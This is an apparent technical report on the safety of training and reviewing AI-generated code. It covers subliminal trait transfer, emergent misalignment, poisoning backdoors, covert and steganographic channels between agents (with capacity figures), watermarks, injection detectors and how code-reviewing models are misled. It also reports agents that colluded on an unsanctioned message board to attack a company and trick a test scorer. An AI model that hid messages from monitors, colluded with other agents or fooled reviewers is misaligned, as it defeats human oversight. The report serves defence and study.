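Feng and colleagues conclude that regularisation, meaning anything that limits how freely training can change a model, strengthens the effect. More data is a form of regularisation because it makes memorising every example harder than learning what they have in common. At higher ranks, training 40 times on the same 10,000 examples worked less well than training twice on 25,800 different ones. Plain gradient descent also worked once there were enough different examples.

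The effect therefore also occurs without LoRA, but LoRA produces it with much less data. A company that uses LoRA to fine-tune a small model on a few tens of thousands of files from one teacher is more exposed than a laboratory that trains all the weights. The laboratory would need far more text from a teacher with the same trait, although laboratories do use datasets of that size. The 500,000 examples all came from one teacher, so the experiment does not show how much a mixture of teachers would weaken the trait.

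Nief and colleagues trained one student under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that identified it as ChatGPT. The student answered "wolf", its teacher's favourite, 97.9% of the time with that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with one that identified it as Qwen. A developer who tests a student under a different prompt from the one used in training could miss the trait completely.

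### Related traits and more complex behaviour

A student may also learn something close to the teacher's trait instead of the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how training on their output changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 answers. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald, for example, could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by more than it raised the probability of "emerald".

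In 75.3% of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental condition, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. In 56.4%, an answer from the same group as the favourite, such as another shade of green, gained more than the favourite did. The pattern also appeared when the training data was Python code, with only 5,000 examples and one pass through them.

A test for one suspected trait is therefore too narrow for real training. If the example company worried that agent A favoured one outdated encryption method, it should check whether the student has become more likely to use any outdated method. This extends Zhao and Zhong's result, since they did not test coding habits.

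Preferences for animals and colours are also much simpler than the habits that would matter in a pipeline. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can transfer a backdoor, better letter counting and a tendency to hack when the student works as an agent. It describes these results as proof that such transfer is possible and warns that the effect is sensitive to the exact setup. The results do not show that it happens in ordinary training, where nobody has built a teacher for the purpose.

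### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In subliminal learning, the harm starts with a teacher that already has the trait, but flawed code can change a model's general behaviour without such a teacher. Betley, Tan and colleagues found this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and received code with a security flaw. The answers did not mention the flaw, and the data contained no opinions or advice.

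The researchers then asked the model eight open questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave dangerous advice. In some, the model proposed that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The researchers had picked the eight questions partly because they drew striking answers. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

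Two control experiments narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure answers to similar requests did not become misaligned. Neither did a model trained on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a security class, so insecure code alone is not enough to cause misalignment. The researchers suggest that the model learns from the apparent intention behind giving flawed code to someone who has not asked for it.

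In another version, the flaws appeared only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never without it, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues later reproduced the main result in three families of open models, including a model with only half a billion weights (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They trained the models mostly on bad medical, financial and sports advice, which made up to 40% of answers misaligned. Insecure code had a weaker effect on the open models, so the 20% figure for GPT-4o does not apply to models in general.

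Most code collected from real repositories is not deliberately flawed, unlike every answer in the 6,000 examples. But Sun and colleagues found that agents rarely mention flaws in their own code unless asked, so a dataset of agents' answers could, like those examples, contain many undisclosed flaws. The main experiments do not establish how large the share of such flaws must be before a model's general behaviour changes.

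Feng and colleagues note that a training penalty for moving away from the original model can keep harmful examples from affecting other behaviour, but the penalties they tested made subliminal learning stronger. Such a penalty might therefore help against insecure examples but make it easier for a teacher's hidden preference to pass to the model being trained.

### A small number of poisoned documents

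An outsider can also put a backdoor into training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a made-up trigger word, then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

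The poisoning attack required a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the dataset. It succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its data.

Someone who controls a few repositories could easily publish 250 files, and the invented `react-codeshift` command spread to almost as many repositories by accident. Developers usually remove exact duplicates before training, which would have reduced many of those copies to one. However, an attacker can make every file different.

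The experiment is much weaker evidence about harmful code. A model can easily learn to produce gibberish after a rare word, partly because no other document in the dataset shows that word followed by anything else. An attacker who wanted the model to answer ordinary requests with insecure code would have to compete with all the normal code in the dataset. The researchers do not know whether the fixed number holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. The poisoned files would also have to get through the developer's filters, and later training could weaken the backdoor.

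### Checks for a training set

Suppose the example company wants a cheap assistant for its library and plans to fine-tune a small open model on the code that agent A has written.

The company should first record which model and version wrote each file, what instructions the model was given, and who could change the file afterwards. Commits that list an agent as co-author provide only part of this information. The company should also save a fixed copy of the dataset with a fingerprint of each file, so nobody can alter a file between review and training. If a problem appears later, the company can use these records to remove everything from one source and train again.

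Next, the company should find out which base model the teacher and the student come from. If they share one, choosing a student from another model family is probably the best protection against subliminal learning. The company may not be able to identify the base model from the product name, since many open models are fine-tuned versions of a few others and some companies do not publish what their models were built from.

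Using a student model with a different base model from the teacher's does not prevent all transfer, because a student from any model family can learn from the content of the text. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transferring positive feelings about Catholicism, Stalin and Ronald Reagan between model families through normal-looking text. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. Code comments and documentation are ordinary text, and visible security flaws in code can carry over in the same way.

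The company should filter the code for those flaws, using the exploit tests it already runs on agent A's work, and remove passwords and hidden text. Filtering is much less reliable against a teacher's preferences. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) had teachers answer ordinary requests while favouring, for example, the United Kingdom. It discarded any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns, such as "Parliament" or "sterling". It then had GPT-5.1-mini check each remaining answer three times, and discarded any answer in which a check found the slightest sign of favour. Students trained on the answers that passed still learned the preference.

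Despite that result, the surviving text may have contained clues to the preference. Feng and colleagues report that people and models could often identify the preference when they examined this data later, so a better filter might have caught more. Number lists and filtered code may contain no such clues, and a filter that judges one sample at a time is poorly suited to detecting a pattern spread over thousands.

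The company therefore also has to test the student's behaviour before and after training. It should put the same questions to the original model, the trained student and, if resources allow, a control student trained on similar code from another teacher. The control helps separate this teacher's effect from the effect of training on code in general.

The tests should include coding tasks with exploit tests, some questions far from programming, and requests under the system prompts used in training and in normal work. They should also include indirect questions, because many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for something unrelated, such as a short story.

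A small trial on 10,000 files may show no effect even if the full run on 500,000 would transfer a trait. The same dataset can also have little effect under one training method and a strong effect under another. The company should therefore test the finished student model, trained with the settings it will use, and repeat the tests whenever it adds much more data or changes those settings.

No practical number of questions will reliably reveal a backdoor whose trigger the company doesn't know. The company has to guard against such backdoors mainly by checking where its training code came from, which is much easier for agent A's own files than for code collected from strangers' repositories.

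## Measuring how much a hidden message could carry in generated code

Subliminal learning passes a trait through data without anyone composing a message, but a model could also deliberately send a message through small choices in its code. Suppose agent A's unpacking module does exactly what the company asked, but agent A orders the imports (the lines that load other modules) in a way that agent B takes as a signal to approve the change. The module would pass every exploit test, and a scan for hidden text or injected instructions would find nothing. The company may never be able to prove that such a message exists, but it can calculate the maximum length of one.

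### Covert channels and the prisoners' problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. Blocking the program's access to files and messages is not enough, because it could encode data in the bill its owner receives, or switch between computing and reading from disk so that another program on the same machine notices the changes in speed. Lampson called the changes in speed a covert channel because they were not intended to carry information at all, and the bill a "legitimate" channel that the program could misuse.

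Generated code is like the bill because the company wants the file, and a hidden message would travel inside it. For a code pipeline, it is simpler to call both of them covert channels. Steganography means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content so that nobody notices it.

Lampson's remedy is masking, in which the customer, not the program, decides what goes into the channel. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list. Where masking requires too many resources, Lampson suggests limiting the channel's capacity. A strict format for bills might reduce the leak to between a few bits and a few tens of bits.

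*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) added an opponent who reads everything. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden inspects all their messages and will put both in solitary confinement if any message looks encrypted, so their messages need to look innocent. In the example pipeline, agents A and B would be the prisoners and the company would be the warden.

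A warden can also change the messages, as American postal censors did during the Second World War when they rephrased telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased". The recipient wrote back, "is father dead or deceased?", apparently because the exact word mattered more than its meaning.

### What a hidden message needs

To hide a message in code, a model must have more than one way to write the file. Otherwise, the text could carry no information beyond what the program does.

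The sender and receiver also need a shared convention. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) explains that both sides must know the set of possible messages, how to encode one and how to decode it. They can agree on this in advance, or each can independently arrive at an obvious choice. Two copies of the same model may arrive at the same choice because they had the same training. An outsider who can edit both agents' instruction files could also give them a convention.

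Finally, a hidden message of any length is harmless unless its receiver can act on it. The receiver could be agent B, which might approve a bad change, or a person who reads the company's public repository to find a password that agent A has hidden in its code. The second case is Lampson's original problem, with the company as the customer and agent A as the untrusted program.

### Counting the free choices

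If *N* versions of a file are equally acceptable, the choice between them can carry at most

*C* = log₂ *N*

bits. Two versions carry one bit, and every doubling of the number of versions adds another. Independent choices multiply the number of versions, so their bits add up.

Suppose agent A's module has eight imports that can go in any order, and 20 names with four suitable options each. The imports have 40,320 possible orders (8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1), so their order can carry 15.3 bits. Each name can carry two bits, so the 20 names can carry 40. The total is 55.3 bits, or about seven bytes, enough for seven characters of plain text.

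Layout, constants and equivalent ways of writing an operation add more capacity for a hidden message. The figures in the table are invented but modest for a hundred-line file.

| Free choice | In the example file | Acceptable versions | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 8 imports | 40,320 | 15.3 |
| Names | 20 names with 4 options each | About 1.1 trillion | 40 |
| Layout | 10 places where a blank line is optional | 1,024 | 10 |
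| Constants | A time limit of 30 to 45 whole seconds | 16 | 4 |
| Equivalent constructs | 12 comparisons, each written as `a < b` or `b > a` | 4,096 | 12 |
| Total | | | 81.3 |

With only the imports and names, agent A would need five such files to leak a 256-bit encryption key. A library of 200 files could carry about 1,400 characters, roughly half a page of text. But the signal to approve a change needs only one bit if agent B already knows what it means. The capacity therefore limits how much data agent A could leak in one file, but not the damage a very short message could do.

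The calculation also assumes that the versions are equally acceptable. Importing a Python module runs its code, so the order of imports sometimes matters, and a reviewer might find one of the four names strange. Either problem would make the true capacity lower than the calculated figure.

### What normalisation removes

Normalisation rewrites code into one standard form that keeps its behaviour and removes arbitrary choices. It is one way to apply Lampson's masking, because the company's tool decides the order of the imports instead of agent A. Sorting the imports turns all 40,320 possible orders into one, so their order can carry log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

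Names are harder to standardize. Suppose a name could be `file_count`, `fileCount`, `file_total` or `fileTotal`. Requiring one naming style reduces these four options to two, but no style rule can eliminate the choice between "count" and "total", so the 20 names still carry 20 of their 40 bits. To remove the rest, the tool would have to replace every name with a label such as `v1` or `v2`, numbered by where it first appears in the standard form.

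| Normalisation step | Bits removed | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 81.3 |
| Sort the imports | 15.3 | 66 |
| Apply one layout | 10 | 56 |
| Write all comparisons in one direction | 12 | 44 |
| Use one naming style | 20 | 24 |
| Replace names with numbered labels | 20 | 4 |

Sorting the imports and using a single naming style reduce the capacity of the imports and names alone from 55.3 bits to 20. Most development teams could accept both steps. Numbered labels make code very hard to read, so the company would probably use them only in a copy for agent B and keep the original for its developers. Agent B would lose the help of good names, and the original could still carry a message to anyone else who reads it.

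The last four bits come from the time limit, which a tool can't standardise without knowing which value the program needs. The table also leaves out the wording of comments, the sample values in tests, the choice of algorithm and the way agent A divides the work into functions. Normalisation therefore helps against the leak of a long secret but much less against a one-bit signal, which needs only one choice that the tool doesn't change.

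The tool must follow fixed rules that agent A cannot change. Having another model rewrite the code is less predictable, because that model makes choices of its own and may keep some of agent A's. Motwani and colleagues similarly consider paraphrasing an insufficient defence, because it leaves variation in what a message means and often makes agents worse at their task.

### Watermarks as measured evidence

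Code watermarks use the same free choices openly and legitimately. A model's provider puts an identifier into generated code so that it can later show which model wrote the code. Watermark studies are useful here because they count the free choices in real files and test how well a message survives editing.

*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) describes a way to add a 24-bit identifier to finished Python files, enough to distinguish about 17 million models or versions. Each variable carries two bits through its naming style, which can be `snake_case`, `camelCase`, `PascalCase` or `ALL_CAPS`. Eight pairs of equivalent constructs, such as `a < b` and `b > a`, or `[]` and `list()`, carry one bit per use. In one example, the line `if num_val <= 1` becomes `if 1 >= NumVal`.

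Their program first converts the file to a standard form and lists every place where it can make a choice. A secret key assigns each place to one bit of the identifier or to one error-correction bit. Several places usually share a bit, so the detector can take a majority vote if someone has changed a few of them. Error correction can fill in bits whose vote is tied.

Files written by GPT-4.1 had room for 92.1 bits on average, in about 109 lines. Files by Llama 4 Maverick had room for 51.7 bits in about 59 lines. Both had room for a little under one bit per line, so the difference comes mainly from file length. These measurements are in the same range as the 81.3 bits of the invented example.

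A defender could use the first step of this method to remove the watermark. A company that converted every finished file to the same standard form would reset all naming styles and constructs to their defaults, which would erase the identifier even if the company didn't know the key.

Three other 2026 watermarks provide a comparison. *MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also changes names and constructs in finished code, and puts the same mark in both so that one can serve as a backup. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to place a mark that survives rewriting by language models. *SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) adds the mark while a model is writing, by making some tokens slightly more likely.

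| Watermark | Bits | Effect on correctness | After renaming | After reformatting | After rewriting by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 24 | All files still parse; no tests run | Whole identifier read in 98.4% of GPT-4.1's files after 2 renames, 58.8% after 8 | No effect | Whole identifier read in 0% to 32.8% of files |
| Nie and colleagues | 4 | Up to 0.14 points fewer programs pass their tests | Mark detected in 96% to 98.7% | Mark detected in 97% to 100% | Mark detected in 51% to 54% |
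| Xu and colleagues | 8 | 2.2 to 7.7 points fewer programs pass | 82% to 84% of bits correct with every identifier renamed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues (RoCoMark) | 4 | Over 99.7% of working programs still pass | Detection score of about 0.90 with half the variables renamed (0.5 is chance) | Not tested | 75.3% of bits correct (50% is chance) |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Reading a whole 24-bit identifier is much harder than detecting a mark or guessing single bits better than chance.

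Studies of the same watermark can report very different survival rates. Nie and colleagues report that ACW, an older watermark, survived renaming in 72% of cases, while Choi and colleagues report 0% survival after only two renames, possibly because the studies implemented ACW or its detector differently. A survival rate from a single study is therefore weak evidence about how a channel would perform elsewhere.

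The effect on correctness depends on when the watermark is added. Methods that edit finished code can use only changes that should preserve its behaviour, and the two such methods in the table whose developers ran tests broke almost nothing. Choi and colleagues checked only that the watermarked files still parsed, which does not show that the programs still work. In Python, for example, the plus sign also joins pieces of text, and swapping those pieces changes the result.

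A watermark added while a model writes code can push the model towards a token that breaks the program. With CodeLlama, an old and fairly weak model, 22.0% of programs passed their tests without a watermark, 19.7% with SynMark and 2.4% with the worst of the older methods that Xu and colleagues tested. A clumsily hidden message could also lower the quality of agent A's code enough for someone to notice.

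Short files have little room for a message. Nie and colleagues also tried seven-bit marks and could fit them into 361 of 760 programs. With ACW, the marks fit into only three, because most of the programs had too few places for its changes.

### What gets through a rewrite

The results for rewriting seem to conflict. When Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to refactor 250 watermarked files, the identifier survived in none of them. They also prove that no mark can survive if the rewritten code depends only on what the original program does, because two files that behave identically would then lead to the same range of rewrites, whatever marks they carried.

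A real model reads the original code as well as working out what it does, so it can keep some of the names and structure. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest rewriter tested, often did this, and the identifier survived in 32.8% of its files. RoCoMark, which was trained on rewritten code, still recovered 75.3% of bits on average after rewriting by five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This test counted only rewrites that still worked.

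A bit that is right 75.3% of the time is not worth a whole bit. If the errors are independent and affect zeros and ones equally, the capacity for each bit sent is

1 + 0.753 log₂ 0.753 + 0.247 log₂ 0.247 ≈ 0.19

so the four-bit mark retains about 0.8 bits of information per program after rewriting. A hundred programs could together still carry about 77 bits. Lampson made the same point about the machine's speed in 1973: with a suitable code, even a very noisy channel can carry a message reliably, only more slowly.

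Watermark figures could underestimate or overestimate the risk from a hidden message. They could be too low because watermarks use much of their capacity to survive editing, and a hidden message would not need this protection if agent B reads agent A's file unchanged. They could be too high because a separate program with a parser and a secret key places the watermarks. The studies measure how much a file can hold, but do not test whether a model could fill that space without such a program.

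### Messages that leave no statistical trace

Many of the watermarked versions would look odd to a reviewer. Few Python programmers write `if 1 >= NumVal`, and a file full of such lines would attract attention. To stay unnoticed, a sender has to consider how often the model normally makes each choice, as well as how many choices are possible.

In the theory of steganography, a hidden message is undetectable if every possible file is as likely to be produced with a message as without one. Inspecting the files then cannot reveal whether they contain messages, however many the inspector (the "warden") collects.

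Generated code can in principle carry a hidden message because a language model's output is partly random. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software that runs the model uses a random number to pick one. Encrypted data looks random to anyone without the key, so the software can use it in place of the random numbers while each token keeps its normal probability. A receiver with the key, the same model and the same preceding text can recover the message from the tokens.

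The amount of data that can be hidden in generated text depends on how unpredictable the text is. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) defines the theoretical capacity of a text as the sum of −log₂ *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each. A token with a probability of 50% contributes one bit, and one with a probability of 99% contributes about 0.01 bits. The entropy is the average of this sum over all the texts the model might write, and no undetectable method can carry more than that on average.

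Recent methods come close to the limit. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports using about 100% of the available entropy for messages of up to 8,192 bits. The tests used two small, old models, OPT-1.3b and Llama-2-7b, to generate ordinary prose rather than code.

Code has less room for a hidden message than prose because its grammar fixes many of the tokens. Modern models also reduce the capacity because they tend to give one token a very high probability, as *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) notes.

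This changes the estimate for the example file. Suppose agent A normally picks its favourite of the four names 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The entropy of one name is then

−0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.85 bits

instead of two, so the 20 names carry about 17 bits instead of 40. If agent A always sorts its imports, their order adds nothing, because any other order would stand out. The undetectable capacity of the names and imports is then about two bytes per file instead of seven. Agent A could send more only by choosing rare names more often than usual, and a company that compared many files might notice.

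The company can estimate these probabilities by giving agent A the same task several hundred times and counting how often it makes each choice. It should then calculate the entropy of each choice separately and add the results. The total may be too high, since one choice can influence another, but overestimating is safer than underestimating. Comparing whole files would greatly underestimate the entropy, because the number of runs limits the result. With 20 runs, for example, the measured entropy can't exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

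This estimate assumes that the runs contain no hidden messages. If agent A already hides messages in its normal output, the company is measuring those messages along with everything else. A copy of the same model that doesn't hide messages would provide a better baseline, but the company has no such copy if the model learned to hide them during training.

The encrypted-data method also requires control of the software that picks the tokens, which a model does not normally have, so the risk comes mainly from an operator, or from an intruder who has altered that software. Always picking the most likely token would remove the randomness the method uses, but a model could still let a password in its context influence which token is most likely.

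### What models have done so far

In laboratory tests by Motwani and colleagues (2024), the models had limited ability to communicate covertly. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports newer laboratory tests in which some 2026 models passed on information they had been told to keep confidential. The newer tests used prose, so they do not show how much a model could hide in code.

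In the best-known case of agents communicating without permission, they used a message board, not steganography. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test in July 2026. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to stay isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and shared files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents ran in separate sandboxes and worked together for days to trick the program that scored the test.

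The board was an unauthorised channel, but the agents were not hiding messages in code. It was closer to what Lampson called a storage channel, a place that one program can write to and another can read. An inventory that listed shared storage, such as the CI cache, might have revealed the board, but counting import orders or normalising names would not have.

None of these studies reports a message hidden in the free choices of generated code outside a laboratory. This is only weak evidence that no such messages exist, because the studies did not search public repositories for them. Nakibly and Babo's census of GitHub would also have missed them, because it left out source code. Even a thorough search might be inconclusive, because an unannounced watermark and a covert message can look the same to anyone without the key.

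## Scanning generated code before another model reads it

The example company can check a file for invisible instructions, malware and security flaws before another agent reads it, though it may never find a message hidden in agent A's choice of names. The table lists five checks in the order the company should run them. The first two follow fixed rules, so persuasive wording in the file can't change their results. The next two rely on models, which a well-written file can mislead. The fifth is a test that runs the code, so it comes last.

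| Check | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove text that people cannot see | HTML comments, invisible and reordering characters | Instructions in plain sight |
| Conventional scanners | Known malware, exposed passwords, common unsafe patterns | Written instructions, and flaws that depend on what the program is for |
| Injection detector | Text that reads like an order to an AI system | Orders that look like normal documentation, and malicious code |
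| Review by a second model | Suspicious or flawed code that matches no known pattern | Flaws the model does not recognise or considers deliberate |
| Test in isolation | What the code does when it runs | Anything that happens only later or elsewhere |

### The cost of removing hidden text

The company should keep the original file and give its agents a cleaned copy. It can normalise the code in the same step.

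Removing HTML comments would have stopped all 43 attacks in the GitHub census. But it would also have deleted 2,238 other pieces of hidden text meant for AI systems, including coordination markers, review settings and notices that projects rely on.

Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author, with each project removing hidden content from outsiders and keeping content from its own members and bots. This would have removed at least 29 of the 43 attacks. Another 13 came from the repository owner's account, and 11 of those were the bait issues aimed at visiting agents. So when agent A reads another project's repository, it should treat the owner as an outsider too. The filter would also keep anything written from agent A's own account, including a hidden instruction that agent A had copied from an issue into a pull request.

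### False alarms when attacks are rare

An injection detector can be very accurate and still produce almost nothing but false alarms. Suppose a share π of all items are attacks, and the detector catches a share *s* of the attacks and wrongly flags a share *f* of everything else. The number of false alarms for each attack caught is

*f*(1 − π) / (*s*π)

The census found 43 attacks, or one in about 3.3 million items. A detector that caught every attack and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other items would raise about 143,000 false alarms across the census, or about 3,300 per attack. At five minutes each, people would need almost 12,000 hours to check them.

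The ratio improves if the detector scans text in which attacks are more common. The table compares this ideal detector with Del Orbe and colleagues' detector, which has published rates of *s* = 89.1% and *f* = 0.3%. Their detector detects a different kind of attack, so its column is only an illustration.

| Text scanned | Items per attack | False alarms per attack caught, ideal detector | False alarms per attack caught, at the published rates |
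|---|---|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 3.3 million | 3,300 | 11,200 |
| Only items with hidden text | 114,000 | 114 | 384 |
| Issues and pull requests of Gemini CLI | 7,200 | 7 | 24 |

The second row includes every attack in the census only because the census counted nothing but hidden text. A real scan with the same limit would miss instructions in visible text.

The last row is an estimate for Gemini CLI, a project whose agents read strangers' text. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the last of the four attacks found in Gemini CLI's repository was number 28,901, so the project had at least one attack for about every 7,200 items. It is an extreme example because attackers had clearly singled it out.

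Suppose only a tenth of all items reach an agent with dangerous tools or secrets. Scanning just that tenth cuts false alarms by 90%. If attackers target only such agents, the number of false alarms per attack also falls, from 3,300 to 330. If they post attacks at random, that number stays at 3,300, but the attacks the company doesn't scan are in text that no such agent reads.

For a small company, the total number of false alarms may matter more than the ratio. If the example company receives 3,000 issues, pull requests and comments a year, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means three false alarms, which a person can easily check. The company can therefore withhold every flagged item from its agents until someone has looked at it.

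However, a rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. The first model in the census flagged 0.7% of the items with hidden text, although it was told to include doubtful cases. A detector that uses a model must also resist instructions in the text it reads. Nakibly and Babo marked where the hidden text began and ended, removed any forged copies of those marks, and told the model never to follow instructions between the real marks. The company should also give the detector no tools.

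### How well models review code

Several recent studies measured how many known flaws or attacks a model finds. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, gave eight models 100 code samples, each with one flaw. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that an automated prover had shown to be vulnerable. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, built 208 working attacks on ten real projects and submitted them to six combinations of review tool and model. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* reports tests on malicious code, including very large files.

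| Study | What the models reviewed | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Thornton | Samples with one flaw each | 89–96% (commercial models), 53–72% (open models) |
| *Broken by Default* | Their own vulnerable code | 78.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | An attack in a single pull request | 42–79% |
| Wang and colleagues | An attack reviewed together with 24 harmless pull requests | 16–22% |
| Cloudflare | Malicious code in files over 3 MB | 12–18% |

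Thornton's high figures come from the easiest task. The samples were written for the test, and conventional scanners could detect every flaw in them. Wang and colleagues' attacks often consist of changes that each look reasonable. In one, the attacker altered a "trust this browser" feature so that a stolen login cookie kept working after the owner changed the password. The reviewer correctly described both changes this required, but mistook them for deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience and did not flag them.

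Splitting an attack across several pull requests left detection unchanged or raised it by up to five percentage points, probably because the reviewer had more chances to notice something. Combining each piece with a genuine improvement and writing a description that explained both lowered detection by 10 to 18 points compared with splitting alone.

Detection fell most when the reviewer saw many changes at once. Three tools running Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 56 to 67% of the attacks when each attack was alone in one pull request, but only 16 to 22% when the same review included 24 harmless pull requests. When the tools reviewed that sequence one pull request at a time, they detected 50 to 60%. Agent B should therefore review each pull request separately. The company should also have a person review very large files, since the file that launched the Miasma worm was 4.3 MB.

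These rates may be too low for current models, because most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested were small, and the best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A more serious gap is that the studies by Thornton and by Wang and colleagues used only flawed or malicious samples, so the company can't use their results to estimate how often agent B would reject sound code. The company can measure this by having agent B review a few hundred old changes that people have already checked carefully.

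Conventional scanners also raise many false alarms, and a model can help filter them out. According to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method tested on industrial code judged 93 to 94% of a scanner's warnings correctly. A model used this way cannot find a flaw that the scanner never reported, so it doesn't replace agent B's own review.

### Misleading comments and reputations

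Thornton also added false comments to the code, such as a claim that a security team had already approved it. Detection rates changed by −5 to +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The comments were fixed in advance, so an attacker who could adjust them after each failure might do better. Cloudflare found that detection fell to 53% when a file contained a certain amount of misleading comment text, but heavy repetition made models more likely to flag the file.

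In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave models the same code with different context. They attributed the code to a principal security engineer or a junior developer, asked the model to confirm that the code met standards or to look for threats, and said that an earlier analysis had found it safe or vulnerable. The context influenced all eight models, with average effects of 18.4% for the author's reputation, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 33.2% for the wording of the request.

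Alarming context led the models to flag more vulnerable code, but the false-alarm rate rose by nearly as much, and the models often called code vulnerable without identifying the actual flaw. An attacker can use reassuring context to make a model miss vulnerabilities. The researchers suppressed up to 97% of the detections in a simulated review pipeline by forging commit details and an earlier scan report. Telling the model to ignore such information did not solve the problem.

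The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Thornton compared false comments with no comments, whereas Shahriar and colleagues compared reassuring context with alarming context, which naturally gives a larger difference. Shahriar and colleagues also put their claims outside the code, where a model may accept them as facts about the file. The company should use one neutral request for every review and leave out the author's name, the description of the change and any verdict supplied with it. It should keep visible comments, because Thornton found that removing them made weaker models miss more flaws.

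Giving the models a scanner's warnings worked better, raising detection to 96.9% in Thornton's tests and recovering 47% of the flaws the models had missed. The test favoured this method because the scanners could detect every flaw in the set. An earlier verdict of "safe" can make a model more likely to miss flaws, so the company should pass on warnings from its own scanner but never a clean result.

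### Whether related models miss the same flaws

If agents A and B run on the same model, B may overlook exactly what A got wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument and cites a study in which tests written by models had similar gaps, while human errors were more varied. But it acknowledges that none of the papers it reviews tested one model writing code and another reviewing it. In *Broken by Default*, models missed 21.3% of the flaws in their own code, but this doesn't show whether a different model would have missed fewer.

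*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the idea more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 artefacts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The reviewers were new sessions of the same model and three models from other developers. Of the errors that either Claude or a reviewer from another developer found, both found 41.2%. For two sessions of Claude, the overlap was 52.2%, so much of the difference between reviewers is ordinary variation between runs.

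One review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

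This modestly supports choosing a different model for agent B, provided it is also capable. Song could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews and had to exclude one run, and many of the planted errors were unrelated to security. In a smaller comparison in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), Codex and Claude Opus also each reported problems the other missed. The article warns against attributing this to the model family, since one reviewer could run code and had about twice the token budget.

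The evidence a reviewer sees may matter more than who made the reviewer. The same article cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which different models reading the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals. When the evidence came from independent sources, approval fell to 22.9%. For agent B, such evidence could include the result of an exploit test that agent A did not write.

### Friendly Fire

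Attackers can exploit a reviewer that can run commands. In a 2026 demonstration called Friendly Fire, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute showed that asking an agent to inspect a library could make it run malware from that library.

The tests covered Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents ran on Linux with no plugins or custom configuration. Claude Code was in "auto-mode" and Codex in "auto-review". In both settings, a classifier approves commands it labels as safe, so the agent does not have to ask the user each time.

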